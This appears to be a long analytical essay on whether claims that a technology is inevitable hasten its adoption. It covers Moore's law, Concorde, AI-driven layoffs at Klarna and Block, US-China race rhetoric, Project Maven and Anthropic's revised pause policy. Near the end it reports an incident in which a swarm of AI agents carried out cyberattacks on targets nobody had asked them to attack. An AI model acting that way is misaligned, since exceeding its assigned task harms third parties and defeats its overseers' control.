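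Some newspaper publishers did move away from print early. In 2012 the owner of The Times-Picayune, in New Orleans, cut printing from seven days a week to three. The Advocate, from nearby Baton Rouge, responded by launching a daily printed edition in New Orleans, and in 2019 its owner bought The Times-Picayune. In Britain, The Independent stopped printing in 2016. Thurman and Fletcher, who study newspaper audiences, found that the total time British readers spent with it fell by 81% over the following year, because people who had read the paper at length now looked at its website only briefly. But the number of readers hardly changed, and the company saved the cost of printing.

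Print has kept shrinking since then, as the executives expected, but their assumption that readers and advertising money would follow them online was less accurate. Even if print was eventually going to disappear, a newspaper could still lose by abandoning it while it brought in most of the paper's revenue.

### A forecast that became a timetable

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled about every year, and he predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he revised his prediction to a doubling every two years, and chipmakers kept roughly to that pace for decades. This pattern is called Moore's law, although it describes what companies achieved rather than a law of nature.

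A new generation of chips requires new printing machines, chemicals, factories and design software, which different companies supply. A machine that can print finer lines earns nothing until the matching chemicals exist, so each supplier wants to be ready when the others are. A shared forecast gives them a date to aim for. From the early 1990s, the American chip industry's association published a roadmap of what each kind of supplier had to achieve and when, and an international version continued until 2016. Moore said in 1996 that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace.

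Keeping to the timetable became harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The expectation of regular doubling may have helped persuade companies to keep paying for this research. The money they made from each generation of chips also helped persuade them, and nobody can say how fast chips would have improved without Moore's law.

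Sociologists study such cases in a field called the sociology of expectations. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, describe expectations as "performative", meaning that they help create the future they describe. A promise about a technology attracts money and allies, and defines what each ally should do. Once people have organised their work around the promise, they are obliged to deliver it. Engineers at chipmakers, for instance, had to meet the next date on the roadmap whether or not they believed in it.

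Borup and colleagues also discuss why confidence in a technology varies. Its developers see its problems every day, while people who have committed money to it from further away often see fewer of them. Virginia's board, most of whose members came from business, may be an example. Borup and colleagues' approach helps explain how promises gain influence, but it does not measure how much later a technology would have arrived without those promises.

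Many companies coordinated their plans around Moore's law and around Itanium, but the industry could test Moore's law at every step. A chipmaker learned within about two years whether the next generation worked, and the industry could then revise its dates. Itanium's backers waited seven years for a first product, and some had given up their alternatives by then.

### Supersonic passenger travel

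In the 1960s many people in aviation expected supersonic aircraft to replace ordinary ones on long routes. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962. On June 5, 1963, a day after news that Pan Am was reserving Concordes, President Kennedy announced that the United States would develop a supersonic airliner. Supporters warned that American manufacturers would otherwise lose their lead to Europe or the Soviet Union. Airlines eventually reserved 122 of the planned Boeing aircraft.

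Congress stopped paying for the American aircraft in 1971, after objections to its cost, noise and possible effects on the atmosphere. Two years later the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the sonic boom, a ban that President Trump ordered repealed in June 2025. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes, but only British Airways and Air France ever flew them, with seven each. Concorde burned too much fuel for each passenger, and it made its last commercial flight in 2003. The Europeans gained very little from winning the race to carry passengers across the Atlantic at supersonic speed.

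Boeing's engineers expected supersonic airliners to take most of the 747's passengers and leave it to carry freight, so they put the cockpit above the main deck to let airlines load cargo through the nose. The 747 sold well as a passenger aircraft for decades and also made a good freighter. Boeing lost little by acting on a mistaken forecast because its design was useful either way, whereas Compaq gave up its Alpha processor when it acted on one.

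### Which prophecies people remember

These cases don't show how often inevitability claims speed up adoption. People remember Itanium and Concorde because they were expensive failures. When a technology succeeds, those who called it inevitable look far-sighted, and few historians ask whether the predictions helped it succeed. Many other claims probably had no effect and left little to write about.

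A historian who collects only notorious failures cannot tell how often claims of inevitability hasten adoption. Suppose experts call 100 technologies inevitable, and this hastens the adoption of 20. Twelve of the 20 succeed, and people credit the experts with foresight. Eight fail, but only three lose enough money to become famous. The historian will find those three and may conclude that such claims usually make companies act too soon. She would find the same three if the claims had hastened the adoption of 60 technologies, as long as no more of the failures became famous.

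A list written in advance avoids part of this problem. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reports that expert judges thought fewer than half had arrived in time, although about 80% of those in computing and communications had. These figures measure the accuracy of one pair of forecasters, not how often their forecasts sped up adoption.

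## Companies that cut jobs or deployed AI ahead of results

Unlike a list of famous failures, surveys include companies that never made the news. In several recent surveys, executives reported whether they had cut jobs or invested in technology before it was proven, and in a few they also explained why.

### Cuts made in anticipation

Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and wrote about the results in Harvard Business Review in January 2026. According to Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, in anticipation of AI, 39% of the executives' organisations had made low to moderate staff cuts, 21% had made large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use.

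The two men founded the Return on AI Institute, an advisory firm that issued the press release *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026). The "thirty times" figure compares anticipatory cuts of every size (60%) with only the large cuts made after implementation (2%). Counting only large cuts in both groups gives a ratio of about ten. Some of the cuts may not have happened yet, because the report counts "actual or planned" reductions, according to HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*. The institute sells advice on getting value from AI and its partner sells training, so both gain if companies think they have moved too fast without help.

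A survey by the consulting firm McKinsey found far fewer cuts. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations, surveyed from May 4 to June 8. Among those whose organisations used AI, 14% said that it had contributed to a fall in total staff over the past year. Davenport and Srinivasan's question was different. It was not limited to one year, and it could count cuts in one department even if the company expanded another. But if most companies had cut jobs for AI, more than 14% of McKinsey's respondents should have noticed a smaller workforce. The 60% probably includes many cuts that were small, planned or only loosely connected with AI.

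In McKinsey's mid-2025 survey, 32% of respondents predicted that AI would reduce their organisation's staff within a year, more than twice the share who later reported a reduction. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern. More than half of the predicted cuts seem not to have happened, even though many respondents to McKinsey's surveys are top executives with the power to make them. Even so, the share who expect AI to reduce staff in the coming year has risen to 39%.

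### Fear of falling behind

Cutting jobs before AI has proved itself is preemptive delegation only if the company does it because it expects others to delegate. Davenport and Srinivasan's figures don't show that companies had this motive. An executive may have cut staff because her own trials of AI went well, and 90% of the organisations in their survey said they were already getting a moderate amount or a great deal of value from AI.

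IBM's survey of chief executives offers more direct evidence of motive. IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics questioned 2,000 of them in 33 countries between February and April 2025. According to IBM's *CEOs Double Down on AI While Navigating Enterprise Hurdles* (2025), 64% said "the risk of falling behind" leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value of those technologies. The figure was 62% in Britain and Ireland, and 77% in Singapore, as TechNode Global reports. Only 37% of the whole sample thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology.

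The question was about investing in "some technologies", which need not include AI, and a company can invest without handing over any decisions. IBM also sells AI and advice on using it. In the foreword, its vice chairman, Gary Cohn, writes that leaders who don't use AI are making "a conscious business decision not to compete". Reading that other chief executives are afraid of falling behind gives a chief executive a new reason to fear the same. Still, IBM reported that only 25% of AI projects had delivered the expected return, a figure that doesn't help its sales.

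Some chief executives also fear for their own jobs. Work Forward cites a survey by the consulting firm BCG in which half of 604 chief executives believed that keeping their job depended on getting AI right by 2026. In the simple game between firms, this belief increases the loss the executive expects from being last, even if the company could easily catch up later.

But a frightened executive can announce progress without delegating anything to AI. HFS Research and the technology firm Wipro surveyed 101 executives at large companies, and HFS concluded that fear of missing out ("AI FOMO") leads them to report progress they cannot demonstrate. Greenberg's *Not Adopting AI?* reports that 75% of senior executives in a survey by WRITER, which sells AI agents, called their company's AI strategy "more for show" than real guidance. HFS and WRITER both sell help with this problem, so they have a reason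 to overstate it. If they are even partly right, though, the fear has changed what companies say about AI more than how they work.

### Three chief executives explain themselves

Luis von Ahn, the head of the language-teaching company Duolingo, argued unusually openly for adopting AI early. In April 2025 he told his staff that Duolingo would be "AI-first" and would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle. He justified the change by its timing, writing that the company could not wait until the technology was perfect and would rather accept occasional small losses of quality than move slowly and miss its moment. After an angry response from users, he said in May that he did not see AI replacing what employees did and that Duolingo was hiring as fast as before.

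In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that he expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts that October. Jassy then told investors that AI was not really behind the cuts, at least not yet, and blamed the layers of management that had built up while Amazon was growing quickly.

*The AI Alibi*, a draft paper by Bapat, Gupta and Urmetzer, compares Jack Dorsey's explanations for two rounds of job cuts at Block, his payments company. He dismissed 931 people in March 2025 and wrote that the aim was not "replacing folks with AI". In February 2026 he dismissed more than 4,000, about 40% of the workforce, and wrote "100 people + AI = 1,000 people". He also predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year, and said he would rather act on his own terms than be forced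 into it later. This is the reasoning behind preemptive delegation, though he also claimed that the tools already worked.

Bapat and colleagues think AI was a cover story for Block's job cuts. Block's shares had fallen 16% since the start of the year, it had written off billions on an acquisition, and the shares jumped 23% after the announcement. An analyst at the bank Mizuho thought the vast majority of the cuts were probably ordinary cost savings. But Bapat and colleagues go too far when they write that only Dorsey's vocabulary had changed between the two memos. Software that writes code had improved a great deal in the eleven months between them, and by mid-2026 31% of the large companies in McKinsey's survey were using it at scale. Dorsey may have had good reasons to change his mind, even if it was also convenient to do so then.

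### Klarna's partial reversal

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is the usual example of a firm that replaced people with AI and regretted it. It froze hiring of everyone except engineers in December 2023, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. Its customer-service assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, launched worldwide only after that. On February 27, 2024, Klarna announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer-service chats. OpenAI adds that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, and that it would improve Klarna's profit that year by an estimated $40 million.

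Fortune (2024) reports that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had an AI-generated double of himself present the company's results to prove that AI could eventually replace every job. In February 2025 he said that AI could "already do all of the jobs" that people do.

Three months later he told Bloomberg that Klarna had gone too far in cutting costs, resulting in "lower quality", and said customers would always be able to reach a person. But the recruitment drive began with two people, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). If the drive grew, the recruits would replace the few thousand human agents Klarna already used through other firms. The AI assistant had never taken over all the work, so Klarna was mostly changing which people did the rest. In the same interview, Siemiatkowski said he expected Klarna's own staff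 to fall from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year.

He later told Big Technology that the headlines about a reversal were wrong. By November 2025, Klarna was claiming that the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, as reported in Global Payroll Association's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Klarna (2026) reported that its headcount was 49% lower than in late 2022, with revenue 104% higher. The company therefore seems to have delegated simple questions successfully, then admitted that it had been too confident about the difficult ones.

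All these figures come from Klarna or its supplier, and Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public for much of this time. "The work of 700 agents" converts a number of conversations into a number of jobs, and the result depends on what counts as dealing with a customer. Fortune (2025) reports that the technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the assistant in 2024 and found that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him on to a person.

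AI does not account for the whole fall in staff either. According to Silicon Canals' *Klarna unveils AI Assistant powered by OpenAI*, Klarna laid off about 700 of its 7,000 employees in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Investors valued the company at $45.6 billion in 2021 and $6.7 billion in 2022, so it needed to save money. Since then it has shrunk mostly by not replacing the fifth of its staff who leave each year.

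Siemiatkowski's forecasts can hardly have changed his own mind. He either already believed them and acted on that belief, or made them because they suited a company that was cutting costs anyway. They may have influenced other people more. After Klarna's announcement in 2024, shares in Teleperformance, a large operator of call centres, fell sharply. Its managers then had to reassure investors about AI, whether or not any clients had left.

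Siemiatkowski also agrees with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's warning about office jobs, and expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030 (Munis, 2026, *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*). He says he bases this on what he has seen AI do at Klarna, not on Amodei's prediction. His forecast is modest and leaves room for a good deal of hiring. If a fifth of 3,000 employees left each year and Klarna replaced none of them, it would have fewer than 2,000 after two years.

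### More AI, but not more firms with profits from it

Large companies have kept expanding their use of AI without much sign of higher profits. In McKinsey's survey, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents in 2026, up from 27% in 2025. Agents are programs that plan and carry out several steps by themselves. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. The share of all respondents who credited AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit stayed at 37%. McKinsey advises companies on AI and has a partnership with OpenAI, so it had no obvious reason to understate the profits.

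These figures are consistent with companies adopting AI agents out of fear, but also with companies making a sensible investment. A company that installs new software has to pay for it, reorganise its data and retrain its staff before it sees a return. The 37% is also a share of companies, so it would stay the same if those already profiting from AI doubled their profits from it. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, and 60% expected their organisation to spend more on it over the next year.

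In another survey, the research firm Gartner questioned 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Angelo (2026) reports that 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce, but that reductions were not correlated with a higher return on investment. This is evidence against the idea that most cuts followed proven gains. It is weaker evidence that the cuts were mistakes, since struggling companies are more likely both to cut jobs and to have poor returns.

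Companies that cut jobs because they expect AI to raise productivity may prevent that gain. A researcher writing in Fortune (2026) argues that layoffs attributed to AI turn employees against it, and that employees' attitude is one of the strongest predictors of whether AI makes a firm more productive. Companies that cut too many jobs can still rehire. A survey of 600 HR managers by Careerminds, which helps dismissed workers find jobs, found that 35.6% of companies had rehired for more than half of the roles they had cut because of AI.

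Cutting a job also does not by itself delegate work to AI. If a company dismisses ten clerks because it expects good software next year, their colleagues may do the work until then, or nobody may do it. But without those clerks, the company will need the software more when it arrives. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of anticipatory disinvestment, and the 29% of organisations that were hiring less in anticipation of AI may be an early sign of it.

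### Other reasons to dismiss people

The simplest alternative explanation is that AI already does some of the work. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, tested this using listed companies' earnings calls. They counted a company as an adopter once it had described using or investing in AI in two consecutive quarters, and compared 1,296 adopters with similar companies that had not adopted it. After the release of ChatGPT, employment grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly at the adopters than at the other companies. Revenue per employee grew about 1.6 points faster at the adopters, although chance could produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. Before ChatGPT, it had grown 1.4 points more slowly.

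This is the best evidence in the record for real gains, and it suggests a modest effect. But Rice and Guerrini classify companies as adopters based on what managers told investors, so they would include a company that mentioned AI to make a planned restructuring sound better. They acknowledge that they cannot observe such plans. Revenue per employee can also rise for a while after any job cut, because customers take time to leave.

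Many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and then borrowing became expensive. The US central bank raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% by the summer of 2023, as excitement about ChatGPT was first spreading. Two economists at Google, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, used the timing to challenge a Stanford finding that AI had reduced the employment of young workers. Half of the supposed losses had appeared by June 2023, and they thought it implausible that companies could have rebuilt their operations around a chatbot in six months. Google sells AI and may not want AI blamed for unemployment, but the objection is a good one. It works less well against preemptive cuts, because a company that stops hiring over what it expects AI to do doesn't have to rebuild anything first.

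Investors can reward a company for blaming job cuts on AI even if the explanation is untrue, as they may have done at Block. They don't always do so. By February 2026, Klarna's shares had lost about 59% of their value since it went public the previous September. AI can also cause layoffs without replacing anyone. Work Forward suggests that large technology companies cut staff mainly to protect their earnings while they spend heavily on AI infrastructure. If so, the companies' forecasts about AI might lead to job losses by justifying that spending, whether or not software could do the jobs.

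In a Resume.org survey that Bapat and colleagues cite, 59% of hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs because it "plays better with stakeholders". New York State lets employers tick a box on their layoff notices to cite automation as a cause. None of the 160 companies that filed notices after March 2025, including Amazon, ticked it, although some had cited AI to investors. Companies may have avoided the box for fear of bad publicity or new regulation, so the unticked boxes don't prove that AI played no part.

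In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs and said an AI voice system had reduced the number of calls. The employees' union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, with data showing that calls were increasing and that the bank was hiring for similar roles in India. The bank admitted an error and reversed the decision. If the employees had accepted that the technology made their jobs unnecessary, they would have had less reason to check the number of calls. Claims that AI is inevitable could therefore make job cuts easier to carry out, even if those claims did not influence the decision.

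### Evidence that could tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different pattern in which companies cut jobs and what happens around the time of the cut.

| Explanation | Companies that would cut most | What would happen around the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Real productivity gains | Heavy users of AI | Output per worker rises first, and few jobs return |
| Earlier overhiring | Those that grew fastest in 2020–2022 | Cuts include jobs that AI cannot do |
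| Interest rates | Those that depend on cheap borrowing | Hiring recovers when rates fall |
| Pleasing investors | Listed companies with falling share prices | Similar private companies cut less |
| AI as an excuse | Those already short of money | Plans for the cut are older than the talk of AI |
| Preemptive delegation | Those whose rivals have announced AI cuts | The cut comes before the software works |

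Executive surveys cannot fill in most of this table, because they record what people say about their motives afterwards. Internal documents would be better, as the Australian case suggests, but companies seldom publish them. Researchers could use payroll records, loan data and dated announcements to distinguish between several of the explanations without anyone's cooperation.

Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of a forecast from that of AI's progress. Suppose a famous executive predicts in May that AI will replace call-centre staff, and over the summer hiring falls by 8% at call centres and 3% at restaurant chains. The prediction might explain the extra five points, but a better chatbot released that spring would produce the same difference, because call centres are also where chatbots are most useful.

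It would help to compare call centres that fixed their hiring budgets for the year in the week before the prediction with those that did so in the week after. Both groups would have had the same software, interest rates and memories of overhiring, but only the second would have heard the prediction before deciding. If the second group budgeted for fewer people, and had not done so in earlier years, the prediction would be the likely reason. The effect of one speech might be too small to detect, because executives have heard many like it, and comparing two neighbouring weeks would miss a belief that had built up over three years.

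## The race argument in governments and AI companies

Companies seldom publish the reasons for their decisions, but governments often do. Legislators question witnesses in public, and presidents explain their orders in the opening paragraphs. Anyone can look up who called AI inevitable or said that a race had to be won, and what the government did next. But readers can't tell from these records whether the argument changed an official's mind or gave him a respectable reason for something he already wanted.

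Most decisions in which American officials cited a race concerned how fast companies may develop AI. A government delegates decisions to AI when, for example, its army lets software pick out targets that analysts used to look for. Dropping a safety rule for developers does not hand over any of the government's own decisions. Faster development may lead to more delegation later because it produces better systems, but either can happen without the other.

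### From "inevitable" to "no pause" in the Senate

In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the oversight of AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes 15 hours of testimony, sorting witnesses by affiliation and grouping statements by theme. Industry witnesses and senators repeatedly said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies had to build it so that it would reflect American values.

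William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same image. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said of the pause in AI development that some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with very few law officers. Leach concludes that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out legislation that would slow AI down.

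Her evidence for this step comes from one senator, Blumenthal, whose words can be read another way. He was predicting what companies and politicians would do, and complaining about a lack of rules. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most powerful AI. A licensing body could slow a company down by refusing a licence, so Blumenthal still wanted to control AI development even though he had given up on a pause.

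The order of the remarks also counts against the idea that senators learned their fatalism from the industry. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing, four months before Dally did at the third. Both were probably repeating a commonplace. Leach has better evidence that claims about AI's benefits grew more confident as they spread. At the first hearing, Altman said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

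Leach also points out that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also warned that strict rules would stall it. If the warning is right, Congress can slow AI, at least in the United States. A senator who noticed this might still oppose strict rules because of their drawbacks, but could no longer say they would have no effect.

Congress passed no general law on AI in those two years. It has also failed for decades to pass a general privacy law, even though hardly anyone thinks such a law is impossible, so its inaction on AI could have causes other than resignation.

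### Opposed camps and a fixed future

People other than industry witnesses also describe AI's course as settled. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos from three camps that agree on little else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects a superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity, the investor Marc Andreessen expects technology and free markets to bring abundance, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) expects AI to deepen existing injustices. The paper argues that each camp treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy.

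The word "unless" weakens this finding. A doctor who says a patient will die without an operation does not think the death is inevitable. MIRI wants governments to be able to switch off the development of superintelligence, and DAIR says communities can refuse to build harmful systems. Neither claims that AI will take over regardless of what people choose.

Still, a camp that offers only drastic remedies could discourage people from trying smaller ones, much as a claim that it is too late can.

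Oldenburg and Papyshev read one text from each camp, and they acknowledge that they do not show how such ideas reach policymakers. Governments also claim that AI is inevitable, so policymakers may get the idea from their own government's strategy. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite research from 2022 which found that official documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive.

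### Who gains from talk of a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could do harm whether or not a race existed. It could lead developers to neglect safety, make it harder for rivals to talk to each other, and help start a real race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing towards superintelligence.

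Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent support, but it documents who used the argument and what they wanted. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after attending Trump's second inauguration, he ran a full-page newspaper advertisement reading "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

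So people who used the argument made money, but this doesn't prove that they made it because of the argument. AI improved a lot between 2021 and 2024, and even a defence department without a Chinese rival might have spent more on it. Transformer also counts up to $10 billion for Palantir, a data-analysis company, among the contracts of this period, but that is the maximum value of an agreement that the US Army signed only in the summer of 2025.

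American administrations have also used the same argument to support opposite policies. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American officials first worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, and later mainly about China. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The Trump administration has cited the race mostly to oppose rules at home, and it allowed Nvidia to sell some AI chips to China again. In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, Hyams (2026), who sits on the board of a political committee that supports AI safeguards, takes those sales as a sign that officials do not believe their own warnings, and calls the race claim a "self-serving con". But officials could sincerely believe that selling chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers.

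Governments can use the race argument to justify either selling chips or withholding them, so the argument does not explain why a government chose one over the other. It may still have made either choice easier to defend.

### What China is trying to do

*Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (Holland Michel, 2023) lists assumptions that have become entrenched without good evidence, including the idea that AI development is a race. One piece of evidence for a race is a 2017 Chinese plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That goal is ambitious, but it is not a plan to build superintelligence before anyone else. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for use instead, calling for AI devices and agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

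The Chinese government also restricts AI more than a state that cared only about speed would. Hyams mentions its rules on children's use of AI and on faked videos, and a court ruling that companies cannot replace workers with AI. In September 2026 the head of China's Ministry of State Security argued that AI threatened the Communist Party's rule and called for more control.

Hyams adds that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. That share measures China's capacity and is partly a result of export controls, so it is little evidence of what China wants. The founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, says he is aiming for human-level AI, and in 2025 the head of Alibaba announced that his company would pursue superintelligence. The critics therefore have a good case about the government's published priorities and a weaker one about Chinese companies. Priorities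 can also change quickly, especially if American leaders keep saying that the winner will take everything.

Correcting the mistaken belief that China is mainly racing to build superintelligence wouldn't necessarily slow the handover of decisions to AI, and could even strengthen the argument for handing them over early. A race to build superintelligence could take place in a few laboratories, but if China's main aim is to use AI throughout its economy and administration, an American government that wanted to keep up would have to do the same in its own offices, hospitals and courts.

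### The cost of holding back alone

Defenders of race framing reply that the rivalry is real however people describe it. China and the United States compete for military power, and their best AI systems are close in performance. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Stanford report that put the gap at 2.7%. A country that slows down alone gives up part of its lead, and with it some influence over the rules other countries follow.

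Anthropic makes this case in a paper on two scenarios for 2028. It argues that democracies must lead in AI, that they are well ahead in computing power, and that their main task is to avoid squandering this advantage. Tarun Chhabra, who advised the Biden White House on technology and later joined Anthropic, made the same argument before the Senate and recommended keeping as large a lead over China as possible (Chhabra, 2025).

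A lead can also allow more caution. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending America's lead to gain time to manage the risks. Similarly, the leading team in *Racing to the Precipice* could take more safety precautions the further ahead it was. On this view, someone who wants careful development should welcome a long lead and be reluctant to give it up.

The race between American and Chinese AI companies is real, but how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down depends on whether Chinese companies would keep up their own pace. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not follow American ones. Chinese companies save effort by training on the answers of American models, copying methods that already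 work, and reading what American researchers publish.

Suppose American companies are six months of progress ahead of Chinese companies and then slow to half speed. If the Chinese companies keep their full pace, they close the gap by half a month every month and catch up after a year. If they slow by a quarter because they have less to copy, they close it by a quarter of a month every month and catch up after two years.

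ChinaTalk also considers having American companies keep developing models but release them later. Chinese companies would then have fewer new models to learn from, and the American lead might stay the same or even grow. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it. These are estimates, because nobody has tried such policies, and Chinese companies would gain less from following American ones as they caught up. The estimates do show that one side can hold back alone for a time without losing its whole lead.

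### American policy in 2025

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released a strong new model the same day, and many people called it proof that America had to hurry. The model cannot have caused the decision, because the Republican platform had promised the previous July to revoke the order, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

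Three days later Trump signed a new order. Oldenburg and Papyshev report that it told the country to act decisively to keep its global leadership in AI. In July his administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. In December another order directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws, on the ground that companies had to be free of burdensome rules to win. Trump's officials cited the race in nearly every major decision. But the first of these decisions fulfilled an older promise to deregulate, so the race may have been a better-sounding reason for a policy they would have followed anyway.

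Most of this policy concerned AI development, but some affected the government's own work. The July plan told federal agencies to give language models, where practicable, to all employees whose work could benefit from them. This delegates very little when employees use the models for tasks such as drafting letters. In April the White House budget office had also told agencies to adopt AI faster, but it kept a safeguard against preemptive delegation by still requiring testing and human oversight where AI could seriously affect people's rights or safety.

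### Software that looks for targets

In April 2017 Robert Work, the American deputy secretary of defence, set up a team called Project Maven. He wrote in the memorandum creating it that the Pentagon had to use AI more effectively to keep its advantage over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors. The team's first task was to write software to find people and vehicles in drone video, which analysts had previously spent hours watching.

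Later versions of Maven, which Palantir supplies, combine many kinds of data and suggest targets. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that American forces had used Maven to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. It also reported that soldiers could correctly identify a tank about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and less than 30% in snow. People still decided whether to strike, but the military had delegated the search for targets to software that was less accurate than the people who had done the work before.

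This looks like preemptive delegation, and the founding memorandum gives a race as one of the reasons. It also gives the reason that drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. An army with no great-power rival would have faced the same backlog, and the first use was to be in the war against Islamic State, which had no comparable AI. Speed is a further reason to accept lower accuracy, because software can search in minutes an area that would take a team of analysts days.

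Wang told Congress that whichever country brought new technology into war-fighting fastest would win. In that kind of race, countries compete over how quickly they delegate to software, which could push an army to use it before testing it properly. The surplus of video is enough to explain why Maven began, but fear of China may have done more to keep it growing after Islamic State had lost its territory.

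### A pause that depends on the lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became dangerous before it had adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under a February 2026 rewrite of the policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that making promises alone did not make sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

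In this case the race argument became part of the rule. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to judge whether its model was dangerous and whether its safeguards were good enough. It now also has to judge how close its rivals are, so an exaggerated report of a rival's progress could prevent a pause that the danger would justify. The change was smaller than it seemed, because the policy had since October 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without comparable protection. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own model would then add little to the risk.

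The company had an obvious commercial interest in not stopping, and its competitors really were advancing. Its reasoning is hard to fault if a pause by one company would only change which company builds the dangerous model first. The reasoning is weaker if other companies would follow a leader's example, as Anthropic had long said they would.

Anthropic's actions in the months after it loosened its policy suggest that it had not simply abandoned caution. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its model Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. A delayed release is not a pause in training, but it is what one would expect under the new rule from a company that believed it was ahead.

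### Amodei's September essay and the replies

By September 2026 the head of the same company was asking the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had greatly sped up the development of better AI since about that summer. The second was that, in an incident involving the company Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones.

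He proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits on the pace, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

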